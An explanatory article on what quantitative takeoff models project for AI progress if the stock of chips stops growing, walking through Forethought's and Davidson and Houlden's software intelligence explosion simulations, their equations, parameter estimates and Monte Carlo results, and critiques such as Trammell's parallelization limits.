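# AI progress with hardware frozen: what quantitative takeoff models project

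## What it means to freeze hardware in a model of AI progress

Takeoff models use equations to project how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do part or all of the research behind new AI systems. Most track growth in both the hardware on which laboratories train and run AI and the software that determines how much laboratories get out of that hardware. A hardware freeze is a run of such a model in which the stock of chips stops growing while software research continues. Modellers use it to study how far and how quickly AI could advance on the chips already in place, and what would eventually stop it.

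Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the main analyses of the frozen-hardware case, counts nearly everything other than chips as software: network architectures, training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, prompting, and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools or work alongside copies of itself). Better chip designs and new chip factories count as hardware, so a freeze rules them out.

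*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips. A hardware freeze switches off both chip loops and keeps the software loop. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Chips that AI had designed or built would therefore arrive late in any acceleration that finished within a year, which makes the freeze a more realistic assumption over that period.

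A hardware freeze stops a laboratory's ordinary chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a growth rate of around 2.2 times a year for OpenAI's stock of computing power. At that rate, a six-month freeze prevents a laboratory from adding roughly half as many chips as it already has, and a three-year freeze prevents a tenfold increase.

### Effective compute

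Modellers combine hardware and software progress in a single measure, effective compute, which is the physical compute used to train a model multiplied by the software's efficiency.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can perform 10^27 operations in a three-month training run. Its researchers then find methods that reach any given level of performance with a hundredth of the computation. In three months, the same chips can now train a model that would have needed 10^29 operations under the old methods. Effective compute has risen by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a factor of ten), with no change in hardware.

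How much two OOMs improve capability is a separate and less certain question. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one "GPT-sized" jump, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship still holds, the laboratory in the example has gained two-thirds of a jump. An earlier framework from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also used OOMs of effective compute to measure the gap between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. Its best guess was four OOMs, and its median simulation crossed that gap in three years. Both compute and software grew in that simulation, so the result is weak evidence about how long the crossing would take with hardware frozen.

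*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes efficiency in training a model from efficiency in running it. Greater training efficiency gives a laboratory a more capable model for the same computation, while greater running efficiency lets it run more copies of a model it already has. Nobody has a good estimate of how many extra researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Researchers usually assume that a given percentage gain in either kind of efficiency raises the research workforce by the same percentage, but Chan and colleagues call that assumption "potentially questionable" for training efficiency.

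Many algorithmic improvements help only after a laboratory has run new computation with the new method. The multiplication also leaves out this delay, counting the gain from the moment of discovery as if the discovery upgraded every model already trained.

### What the chips are doing

An AI company uses its research compute to train its main models, to run experiments that test research ideas, and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do the research themselves.

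A software improvement helps training, AI researchers and experiments in different ways. The same training run yields a better model. The same chips can run more copies of the AI researchers, or run them faster. An experiment of a given size takes less compute, so the laboratory can run more of them. But if experiments are meant to show what works at the scale of the newest models, that scale has grown too, and the laboratory may not be able to run any more full-size experiments than before. Much of the disagreement about frozen hardware is about how well small experiments can substitute for large ones.

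A freeze fixes the total hardware across the three uses. Whether it also fixes each use's share depends on the model, and papers are not always explicit about this. Forethought allows chips to be reassigned between uses. Because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, it argues, a company that has finished a training run can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The AI workforce can therefore grow suddenly when research is automated, without any new hardware. However, chips running AI researchers are not available at the same time to train a successor or test ideas.

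The simplest models assume that all the hardware is used to run AI researchers, with none needed for training or experiments. Chan and colleagues do much the same in the growth equation of their supplement, which they say leaves out compute and data bottlenecks for simplicity. More detailed models include experiment compute as a separate input. In these models, a freeze holds that input constant while AI labour multiplies, so progress can stall for lack of experiments however many researchers there are.

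Figures on the split would help modellers choose between these treatments, but outsiders mostly lack them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Until such figures are available, modellers largely have to use their own judgement to set the allocation in a takeoff model.

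### Two different freezes

Two scenarios go by the name of frozen hardware, and people often quote results from one as if they applied to the other.

In a freeze at automation, compute grows as usual until AI can do all of AI research, then stays constant. Forethought studies this case and calls the triggering technology ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In a dated freeze, compute growth stops on a chosen day, such as the start of 2027, whether or not AI can do all of AI research by then. Studying a dated freeze requires a model that begins in the present, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which projects when AI will reach milestones like the Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and, later, superintelligence.

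The timing of a freeze matters because it determines who does the research afterward. After a freeze at automation, AI does all of it, so every gain in software enlarges or improves the workforce that will find the next gain. After an early dated freeze, people still do much of the research. Better software does not produce more people, so it speeds up later research only weakly, and human researchers run fewer experiments than they would have with more chips. A dated freeze also delays full automation, which a freeze at automation takes as given.

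The amount of hardware differs as well. If automation comes three years after the date of a dated freeze, and compute keeps growing at the 2.2 times a year that Epoch AI reports, freezing hardware at automation leaves about ten times as many chips in place. So a forecast that a dated freeze would slow progress severalfold can be consistent with a forecast that progress would accelerate after a freeze at automation.

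A slowdown in compute growth is a milder version of a freeze that starts on a set date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models one using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending to 2030. In that scenario, which the paper describes as primarily illustrative, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

In all of these scenarios, the chips that exist on the day of the freeze keep running. They perform as many operations in the following year as in the year before, so a laboratory can go on training new models, running experiments and using the models it has. Nothing slows down on the first day, and the loss grows gradually as the laboratory goes without the chips that would have arrived. If a government instead shut down nine-tenths of a company's data centres, that would be a cut, and it would affect all three uses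 of compute immediately.

### The growth model in words

Most work on frozen hardware borrows a model from the economics of innovation. In this model, research effort produces better software, but further improvements become harder to find as software improves. Researchers working at the same time also partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the staff less than doubles the output. Even without this duplication, the model shows how progress can either speed up or die away, as Forethought illustrates with a toy example.

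In the example, a fixed stock of chips initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
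|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When the requirement triples, the workforce cannot keep up, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Forethought calls this a fizzle. When the requirement rises by only half, the workforce grows faster than the requirement, and each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with no added hardware. The threshold between the two outcomes is a requirement that exactly doubles, in which case doublings continue every two months indefinitely.

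Economists summarise this balance with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With AI doing all the research on fixed chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The two columns of the table correspond to r values of about 0.6 and about 1.7.

The infinite efficiency that the accelerating column reaches eight months after automation is a mathematical artefact. Chan and colleagues note that models of this family break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. At some point, therefore, r must fall below 1.

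The toy example leaves out duplicated work. It assumes that two AI researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one, which is optimistic when a laboratory may be running a million copies of the same system. Suppose instead that output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four write twice as many papers as one. The accelerating column then takes 2 months for the first doubling, 2.1 for the second and 2.25 for the third. Progress now slows instead of accelerating, even though ideas are no harder to find than before. A square root is a severe penalty, chosen for easy arithmetic, but it shows how much can depend on a parameter that gets far less attention than r.

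### Why modellers run the case

One reason to freeze hardware is to keep the analysis conservative. Forethought expects companies to keep adding chips after AI automates their research, and argues that this makes an intelligence explosion more likely than its frozen-hardware analysis implies. If software alone can sustain rapid progress, the sceptical argument that chip factories are too slow to do so is much weaker.

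The frozen case is a lower bound only if the modeller has adjusted r for the freeze. Existing estimates of r come from decades in which compute was growing fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress in those data may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improves performance a great deal at high training compute but relatively little at low compute. If a projection stops hardware growth but keeps the old r, the freeze makes it conservative and the unadjusted r makes it optimistic, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

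The other reason is to find out what a cap on compute could achieve. Forethought observes that most proposals for governing AI rely on controlling hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for models above a training-compute threshold. Software progress makes such thresholds less effective. After the hundredfold gain in the earlier example, a model that once needed 10^27 operations to train needs only 10^25, so a rule that applies from 10^26 upwards no longer covers it.

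In September 2026 Chan and colleagues, including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, urged policymakers to develop ways to pace and constrain how automated AI research scales up, including options to pause particular workloads in data centres. Such calls made it a practical question how much AI progress would continue if the supply of new chips stopped.

Forethought argues that if hardware were frozen once AI research was automated, software would still improve a good deal, even without an explosion. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, well below the level needed for an explosion. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so five doublings take about 300 days and improve software roughly thirtyfold. By Forethought's rough comparison, leading AI systems now gain about that much in a year from hardware and software combined. The thirtyfold gain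 would come on top of systems that can already do all of AI research.

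## A simulation that freezes compute once AI research is automated

Forethought's toy example shows how software progress on fixed chips could speed up or die away, but not how much progress to expect. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by simulating a freeze at automation. The simulation starts on the day an AI company begins using systems that can do all of its research, and the company's compute stays constant from then on. They define these systems as 30 AIs for every human researcher, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times faster, so research labour jumps 900-fold. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand a result or check its safety, and that each doubling of effective compute improves capabilities as much as it has in recent years.

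They conclude that software alone would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, but is unlikely (about 20%) to produce more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from compute and software combined, roughly one order of magnitude of effective compute.

### Three equations and one condition

The first equation gives the rate at which software improves:

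dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, R is research input, and a is a constant that helps set the starting pace. The exponent λ is the parallel-work penalty. At the median of 0.6, doubling the research done at one time raises the pace by about 52% instead of 100%. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At the median of 0.25, each doubling of software cuts its growth rate by 16% if research input stays the same.

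Research input combines two ingredients:

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L is cognitive labour, C is experiment compute, and b and c are constants. The median α of 0.5 gives labour and experiments equal weight. The equation has the Cobb-Douglas form, which fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, so more labour can always make up for missing experiments, though at a worsening rate. With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute would eventually cap the pace of research.

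The third equation closes the loop:

L = d · S

With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour is proportional to software, with d as the constant of proportion.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software as a constant times S^(λα−β) · C^(λ(1−α)). Compute is fixed, so only the first factor varies. When software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. At the median values, the doubled workforce raises the growth rate by 23% and the harder problems lower it by 16%, for a net gain of 3.5%.

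Davidson and Houlden then rewrite this with two parameters in place of three:

r = λα/β and p = λα

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent is negative and doublings get faster when r is above 1, the same threshold as in the toy example. Because this r includes both λ and α, it already accounts for the penalty for parallel work and the drag from fixed experiments. Lowering an estimate of this r to allow for duplicated effort would therefore count that penalty twice.

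The other parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labour suddenly doubles. It determines how fast progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. Working with r is practical because researchers can estimate it directly by comparing growth in research effort with the resulting growth in efficiency, whereas λ, α and β are hard to separate.

The condition is easier to meet than a growth economist might expect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* contrasts it in a note with a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which technology can reach infinity in finite time only if β is below zero, meaning ideas get easier to find. In the Davidson-Houlden model, progress can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find, because software also enlarges the research workforce.

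### What counts as a doubling of software

In these equations, Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it has improved enough to help research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. They estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. More efficient training also yields a smarter model, and they judge one doubling of training efficiency to be worth about two doublings of the number of copies. By their definition, software has therefore been doubling about every three months.

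They also assume that software and compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress. With compute frozen, a year of AI progress therefore takes two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings. Eight software doublings are four doublings of training efficiency, a 16-fold gain that they round to tenfold when they equate a year of progress with one OOM. The OOM figures below use this rounding and would be about 20% higher without it.

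Three years of progress is 24 software doublings, or 17 million times as much research labour in the model's units. No laboratory could run that many extra copies on fixed chips, and if it could, most of them would have nothing useful to do. Most of the increase has to come from smarter and faster AI researchers, which the model converts into an equivalent number of copies.

One reader doubted that the conversion makes sense, since a superhuman researcher might do in a month what no number of ordinary ones could. Davidson replied that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions that should roughly cancel. It treats extra intelligence as extra copies, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit. The result is reasonable as long as each step in intelligence speeds up research about as much as the last. The evidence for this comes from differences between human researchers, and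 there is almost none from beyond the human range.

### Adding a ceiling

With r fixed above 1, software would become infinitely good in finite time, as in the toy example. Davidson and Houlden prevent this with a ceiling, their estimate of the effective limits of software. Every doubling subtracts the same amount from r, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The whole simulation then repeats four steps:

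```
software = software × 2
time = time + doubling time
doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
r = r − (starting r / doublings from start to ceiling)
```

The straight-line fall in r is a convenient guess that, according to the paper, could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse well before software reaches its limit if later improvements need huge experiments that the fixed stock of chips cannot run. Or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of that limit.

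The ceiling lies 6 to 16 years of progress above the starting point, with a median of 11. At eight software doublings per year of progress, the median ceiling is 88 doublings away. The paper's note on the conversion mentions four doublings of effective compute a year, which would make it 44, but only 88 fits the published results. At four doublings a year, even the most distant ceiling would allow only 64 software doublings, or eight years of progress, yet 18% of runs achieve ten years.

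### The median run, worked by hand

If every parameter takes its median value, software was doubling every three months before automation, and automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05. The second doubling takes 11.0 days, which is 2^−0.05, or 0.966, times as long as the first. By then r has dropped by 1.2/88, to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. Repeating these steps gives the following run.

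| Software doublings completed | Months since automation | r | Days for the next doubling | Software pace, relative to before automation | Years of AI progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| 29 | 9.0 | 0.80 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 12.3 | 0.71 | 18 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 44 | 19.3 | 0.60 | 43 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 49 | 29.0 | 0.53 | 94 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

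Software progress accelerates for less than five months and peaks at nearly 11 times its previous pace. Most of that speed is present on the first day, and the feedback loop raises the initial pace by only a third before diminishing returns start to slow it.

The first year yields about 4.4 years of progress, or 4.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The second year yields 1.4 years of progress and the third about half a year. After about 20 months, AI progress has slowed to its pace before automation, when new chips also contributed. After 29 months, software progress alone has slowed to its old pace, and the simulation has produced about six years of progress in total.

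The simulated software never gets near the ceiling. Thirty years after automation, it has covered about 8 of the 11 years of progress, and the next doubling takes more than a decade. The ceiling slows progress much earlier by lowering r. Without it, r would stay at 1.2, each doubling would be 3.4% shorter than the one before, and software would become infinitely good after 11 months.

In the median run, progress accelerates for only about two orders of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one. On this point, the median run is closer to the sceptics' view than the paper's headline suggests. The larger disagreement is over how much more progress follows after the acceleration ends, while the pace is still several times what it used to be.

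### What thousands of runs give

A single run with median inputs hides how uncertain the inputs are. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
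| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The simulation draws the distance uniformly from its range. It draws the other three parameters from log-uniform distributions, which make equal ratios equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. In about 58% of runs, r is above 1 and progress accelerates at first.

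One technical objection is that drawing p and r independently is odd because they share the factor λα. A high p with an unchanged r implies a high β, even though nobody chose a high value for β. Davidson and Houlden reply that this fits their evidence, which bears on r. If r is fairly well known and λα turns out to be large, β must be large too.

In 57% of the runs, software improvements produce at least three years of progress within one year, which is three OOMs, or a thousandfold gain in effective compute. In 18%, they produce at least ten years of progress, or ten OOMs, within one year. The chance of at least three years of progress within four months is about 40%, and the chance of at least ten years is about 10%. The results are almost the same in a variant where the company uses part of each software gain to shorten its training runs.

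A simple calculation that ignores feedback comes surprisingly close to both one-year figures. Three years of AI progress is equivalent to six years of software progress, so fitting it into one year without feedback would require an initial speed-up of at least six. Under the log-uniform distribution, the probability of that is 60%. Ten years of AI progress would require an initial speed-up of at least 20, which has a probability of 17%.

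The match is partly luck, because feedback changes individual runs but its effects nearly cancel in the totals. Some runs that start fast slow down or reach their limit, while some that start slowly accelerate enough to make up for it. Someone who accepts the range for r but rejects the range for the initial speed-up should expect quite different headline numbers, even though the debate about software intelligence explosions has mostly been about r.

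Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would require something outside the model. Either software would need room to improve by 30 orders of magnitude, about twice as many as the highest limit they consider allows, or a new paradigm would have to deliver large gains in capability without large gains in effective compute.

To illustrate the smaller numbers, they point out that three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They also use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of the effect of a millionfold increase in effective compute. Six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of a top expert, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each of the 30 million would also surpass the best human expert by about three times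 the gap between that expert and a median one. This example starts with AIs a little more capable than their definition of full automation requires, since that definition only requires AIs to match the average researcher at the company.

The scenario *AI 2027* projects faster progress than the typical simulation run. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert its median forecast to six years of progress in 8 months and ten years in 13 months. They estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

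### When automation arrives gradually

The main simulation switches full automation on overnight. In reality, weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements. If full automation speeds up software progress 30 times, earlier systems may already have sped it up 10 times, in which case the main simulation would overstate the remaining gains.

Davidson and Houlden's gradual-boost variant starts before full automation, with AI speeding up software progress by 10%. The boost rises over five years to a maximum drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. Compute grows 4,096-fold over those five years and then stays fixed.

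The variant also starts from a higher median r, 1.7 instead of 1.2. The main simulation's 1.2 includes a deduction for the improvements that researchers would use up before full automation. The variant simulates that period directly, so it omits the deduction. Software also begins further from its limits in the variant, so the median ceiling rises from 11 years of progress to 14.

| Progress from software | Period | Main simulation | Gradual boost |
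|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 12% | 24% |

(The comparison table for the variant puts the main simulation a point below the headline figures of 57% and 18%.)

The gradual version has nearly double the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one, and Davidson and Houlden presume this is because its inputs are more aggressive. Davidson later told a reader that, with the same inputs, the gradual version gives a slower takeoff than the main simulation. Rough arithmetic with the published equations supports this. With the main simulation's median inputs, the fastest year in the gradual version yields a little over two years of progress, about half as much as in the sudden version. With the raised inputs, the gradual version's fastest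 year yields nearly eight.

The same arithmetic puts that best year around the second year of the ramp, when AI has sped up research only about threefold and compute will keep growing for about three more years. It can come this early because the published equations apply the whole feedback loop from the first day, as if AI were already doing all the research, when people would still be doing much of it. The 32% therefore probably overstates the effect of a gradual start. It also describes a world in which much of the acceleration happens before compute stops growing, so the 18% from the main simulation is the better guide to a hardware freeze, even though it assumes a sudden start.

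### Putting compute growth back

Davidson and Houlden also consider the freeze a conservative assumption. When readers asked how much difference continued compute growth would make, Davidson gave two rough answers.

The cautious adjustment adds the progress that compute growth would have brought anyway. Compute growth accounts for half of recent AI progress, so it contributes half a year of progress each year. A forecast of four years of progress in one year therefore becomes four and a half.

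The other answer accounts for compute also speeding up software research. If r is 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually leads to one doubling of software, so compute growth adds a whole year of progress per year. For r of 1 or more, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make research two to three times faster, counting both smarter models and more copies. A reader expected progress after automation to be roughly proportional to compute, and Davidson agreed that his estimate was close to proportional.

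However, a faster pace does not increase the year's progress proportionately, because r falls with each doubling of software, no matter how quickly the doublings come. Davidson gave the example of an explosion that makes ten years of progress in six months instead of twelve, but still makes only about 11 years of progress in the full year. Similarly, doubling the median run's speed throughout, which he suggested as a stand-in for doubling compute, raises its first-year progress from 4.4 years to 5.9.

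Where r is below 1, a freeze changes the long-run outcome as well as the speed. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates how much automation speeds up progress when compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. Software progress speeds up partly because the research workforce grows with compute instead of with hiring. Each improvement also leads to r further improvements, each of which leads to r more, and so on, which multiplies the resulting pace by 1/(1 − r). An r of 0.5 doubles the pace and an r of 0.8 multiplies it by five. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would be 3.3 times faster and AI progress as a whole about 2.1 times faster.

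If r is below 1, automating AI research gives a lasting speed-up when compute keeps growing, but only a temporary burst when compute is frozen. Evidence that r is below 1 would therefore rule out sustained acceleration from software alone, but it would not show that automating research makes little difference while companies keep buying chips.

How much the freeze matters also depends on where the simulation starts. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as a 900-fold increase in research labour, which is a compromise between two problems. With a looser definition, such as a tenfold increase, the simulation would have begun slowly and built up over several years, and leaving out compute growth over that time would have been a serious omission. With a stricter one, such as a 100,000-fold increase, much of the explosion would have happened before the simulation began.

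### How much weight the numbers can bear

Soon after the paper came out, a reader who had gone through it twice objected that its methods were too elaborate for its evidence. It has growth equations, a Monte Carlo simulation and 40 pages of estimates, but several of the inputs are guesses. The reader's main example was the allowance for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm, which the paper puts at 3 to 30 times. The reader asked why it couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The reader feared that busy people would see the formal presentation and assume the forecast rested on much more evidence than it does.

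Davidson agreed that the distance to the ceiling is far more uncertain than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts. But he defended the modelling, saying that the simulation is four lines of code, that most of the paper estimates the inputs from several angles, and that writing the assumptions as a program lets critics replace them and see what changes.

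Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They add that the model assumes smooth trends, so it underestimates both the chance that AI progress stalls soon after automation and the chance that a new paradigm carries it much further.

Neither side is wrong about the paper, but the objection weakens some of its numbers more than others. The median run completes three years of progress in about seven months, having covered roughly a quarter of the distance to the ceiling, so raising the ceiling makes little difference to it. When Davidson raised the top of the range by six OOMs in reply to another reader, the probability of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the probability of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%. The guess about the brain's learning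 algorithm therefore matters a lot for the 18% figure and very little for the 57%, which depends mostly on how much faster research goes on the first day after automation.

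## How fast the loop starts and what delays it

Davidson and Houlden define the initial speed-up as how many times faster software improves on the same chips as soon as AI does all the research, compared with 2020 to 2024. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates this jump from whether progress then accelerates, how fast it eventually gets, and where it levels off. A laboratory could jump to 20 times its old pace and start slowing down the next day. In the Davidson-Houlden simulation, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its peak pace, but does not affect whether progress accelerates.

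### Estimates of the initial speed-up

Full automation multiplies research labour by 900 in the simulation, but duplicated work and shared chips keep research from going 900 times faster. Davidson and Houlden collect these estimates of how much faster it would go:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey, one question about the total gain | 10 times |
| Survey, separate questions about each source of gain | 28 times |
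| Survey, how much less each person gets done with less compute | 21 times |
| Simple growth model | 15 times |
| *AI 2027*, for a superhuman coder | 5 times |
| *AI 2027*, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417 times |
| Thought experiment about a laboratory with fewer, slower researchers | Large, no figure |

The first two surveys asked researchers what they would gain from abundant cognitive labour. The third started from compute. If 900 times as much labour shares the same chips, each unit of labour has a nine-hundredth of the compute for experiments, so the answer depends on how well researchers can work with less compute. Only five researchers took part in the surveys, and breaking the question into parts nearly tripled the answer. The survey figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular number, though they suggest that these researchers expected a gain in the tens rather than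 the hundreds.

The *AI 2027* figures are for a superhuman coder, which falls short of full automation as Davidson and Houlden define it, and a superhuman AI researcher, which exceeds it. The gap between 5 and 417 is too wide to be much use for estimating the case in between. The thought experiment compares today's laboratories with one that has fewer and slower researchers. If that laboratory would fall far behind, then today's laboratories should likewise fall far behind an automated one.

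Much larger surveys of AI researchers have covered a broader question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a series by Grace and colleagues on whether technological progress as a whole would become more than ten times faster soon after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 edition, the median respondent gave this a 20% chance of happening within two years. Someone could hold that view and still expect a tenfold speed-up in AI software, which does not have to wait for factories or field trials. Specialists also disagree about how rapid and significant the automation of AI research will be, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop organised by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

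The growth-model estimate is the easiest to check. It uses the median values from the simulation, with α (the weight of labour relative to experiments) at 0.5 and λ (the parallel-work penalty) at 0.6:

- Researchers who think 30 times faster speed up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times.
- Thirty times as many researchers speed it up by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8 times.
- Together they speed it up by 5.5 × 2.8, or about 15 times.

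Faster thinking helps more than extra researchers because a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate anyone's work. The calculation therefore applies λ only to the number of researchers. The simulation's own equation applies λ to all research input, so 900 times the labour gives 900^0.3, or 7.7 times the pace. If the whole increase came from faster thinking and λ did not apply, the result would be 900^0.5, or 30 times the pace. So even with agreed values for α and λ, the estimate can vary fourfold depending on how much of the new labour comes from faster thinking rather than extra researchers.

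Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than the growth-model estimate and all three survey estimates. They lowered their numbers because weaker AI systems will already have used up the easier improvements. The stricter equation also supports their median, although they don't give it as a reason. Their upper bound is close to the roughly 30-fold limit that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* derives from one formula for scarce experiment compute. The median of 8 is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how far to discount a few rough estimates.

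### When researchers get in one another's way

The model needs a rule for how much each further increase in AI labour helps after the first day. Davidson and Houlden keep λ constant. If experiments are also held fixed, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 8 times faster, a million times as much makes it 63 times faster, and a billion times as much makes it 500 times faster. Under this rule, a laboratory with enough AI researchers could reach any rate of progress.

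In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report from Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right. He gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes with today's tools. Engineers have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could let them do more of this at once, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

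The report is theoretical and contains no measurements. Trammell adds an input to the standard growth model that he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Labour and compute count only up to the amount that current parallelization technology can use. Suppose a laboratory's tools can coordinate its 10,000 AI researchers, and better software then doubles that workforce. If the tools improve only enough to coordinate 12,000 researchers, the other 8,000 add nothing.

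What happens after automation then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the standard model's conclusions still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology under research, progress explodes more slowly.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

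Trammell thinks parallelization technology usually kept up in the past, when research workforces grew slowly, so historical data would not show a limit that takes effect when the workforce explodes. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model and the standard one both predict that software alone will not explode on fixed inputs. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but his does not determine whether one would occur.

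He gives two reasons to expect a limit in AI research. First, experiments and training runs contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. A hardware freeze rules out faster chips, leaving only software that needs fewer sequential steps. Second, a million AI researchers have to coordinate so that they don't repeat one another's plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across the promising directions.

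Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the number that can usefully work together could make a large one-time jump. This would help most at the start of an explosion. AI researchers may also become smarter and more varied in how they think, even if their number doesn't grow. Copies of a model currently share the same biases, which makes a large team of them less useful than you would expect from its size.

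It is unclear how far smarter researchers could make up for a limit on their numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model from October, treats efficiency gains as population growth for AI labour and concludes that better capabilities cannot sustain acceleration without them. If that is right, sustained acceleration depends on adding more AI workers, which Trammell thinks could cause congestion. The model keeps λ constant, so it does not capture that congestion.

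λ could also fall as the population of AI researchers grows, which is a compromise between a constant penalty and a hard limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which sets λ at 0.75 in its estimates for technology as a whole, suggests that a growing population might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that is harder to share out. A λ of 0.75 would raise the growth-model estimate of the initial speed-up from 15 to about 20, but if λ started there and then fell, much of the later feedback would be lost.

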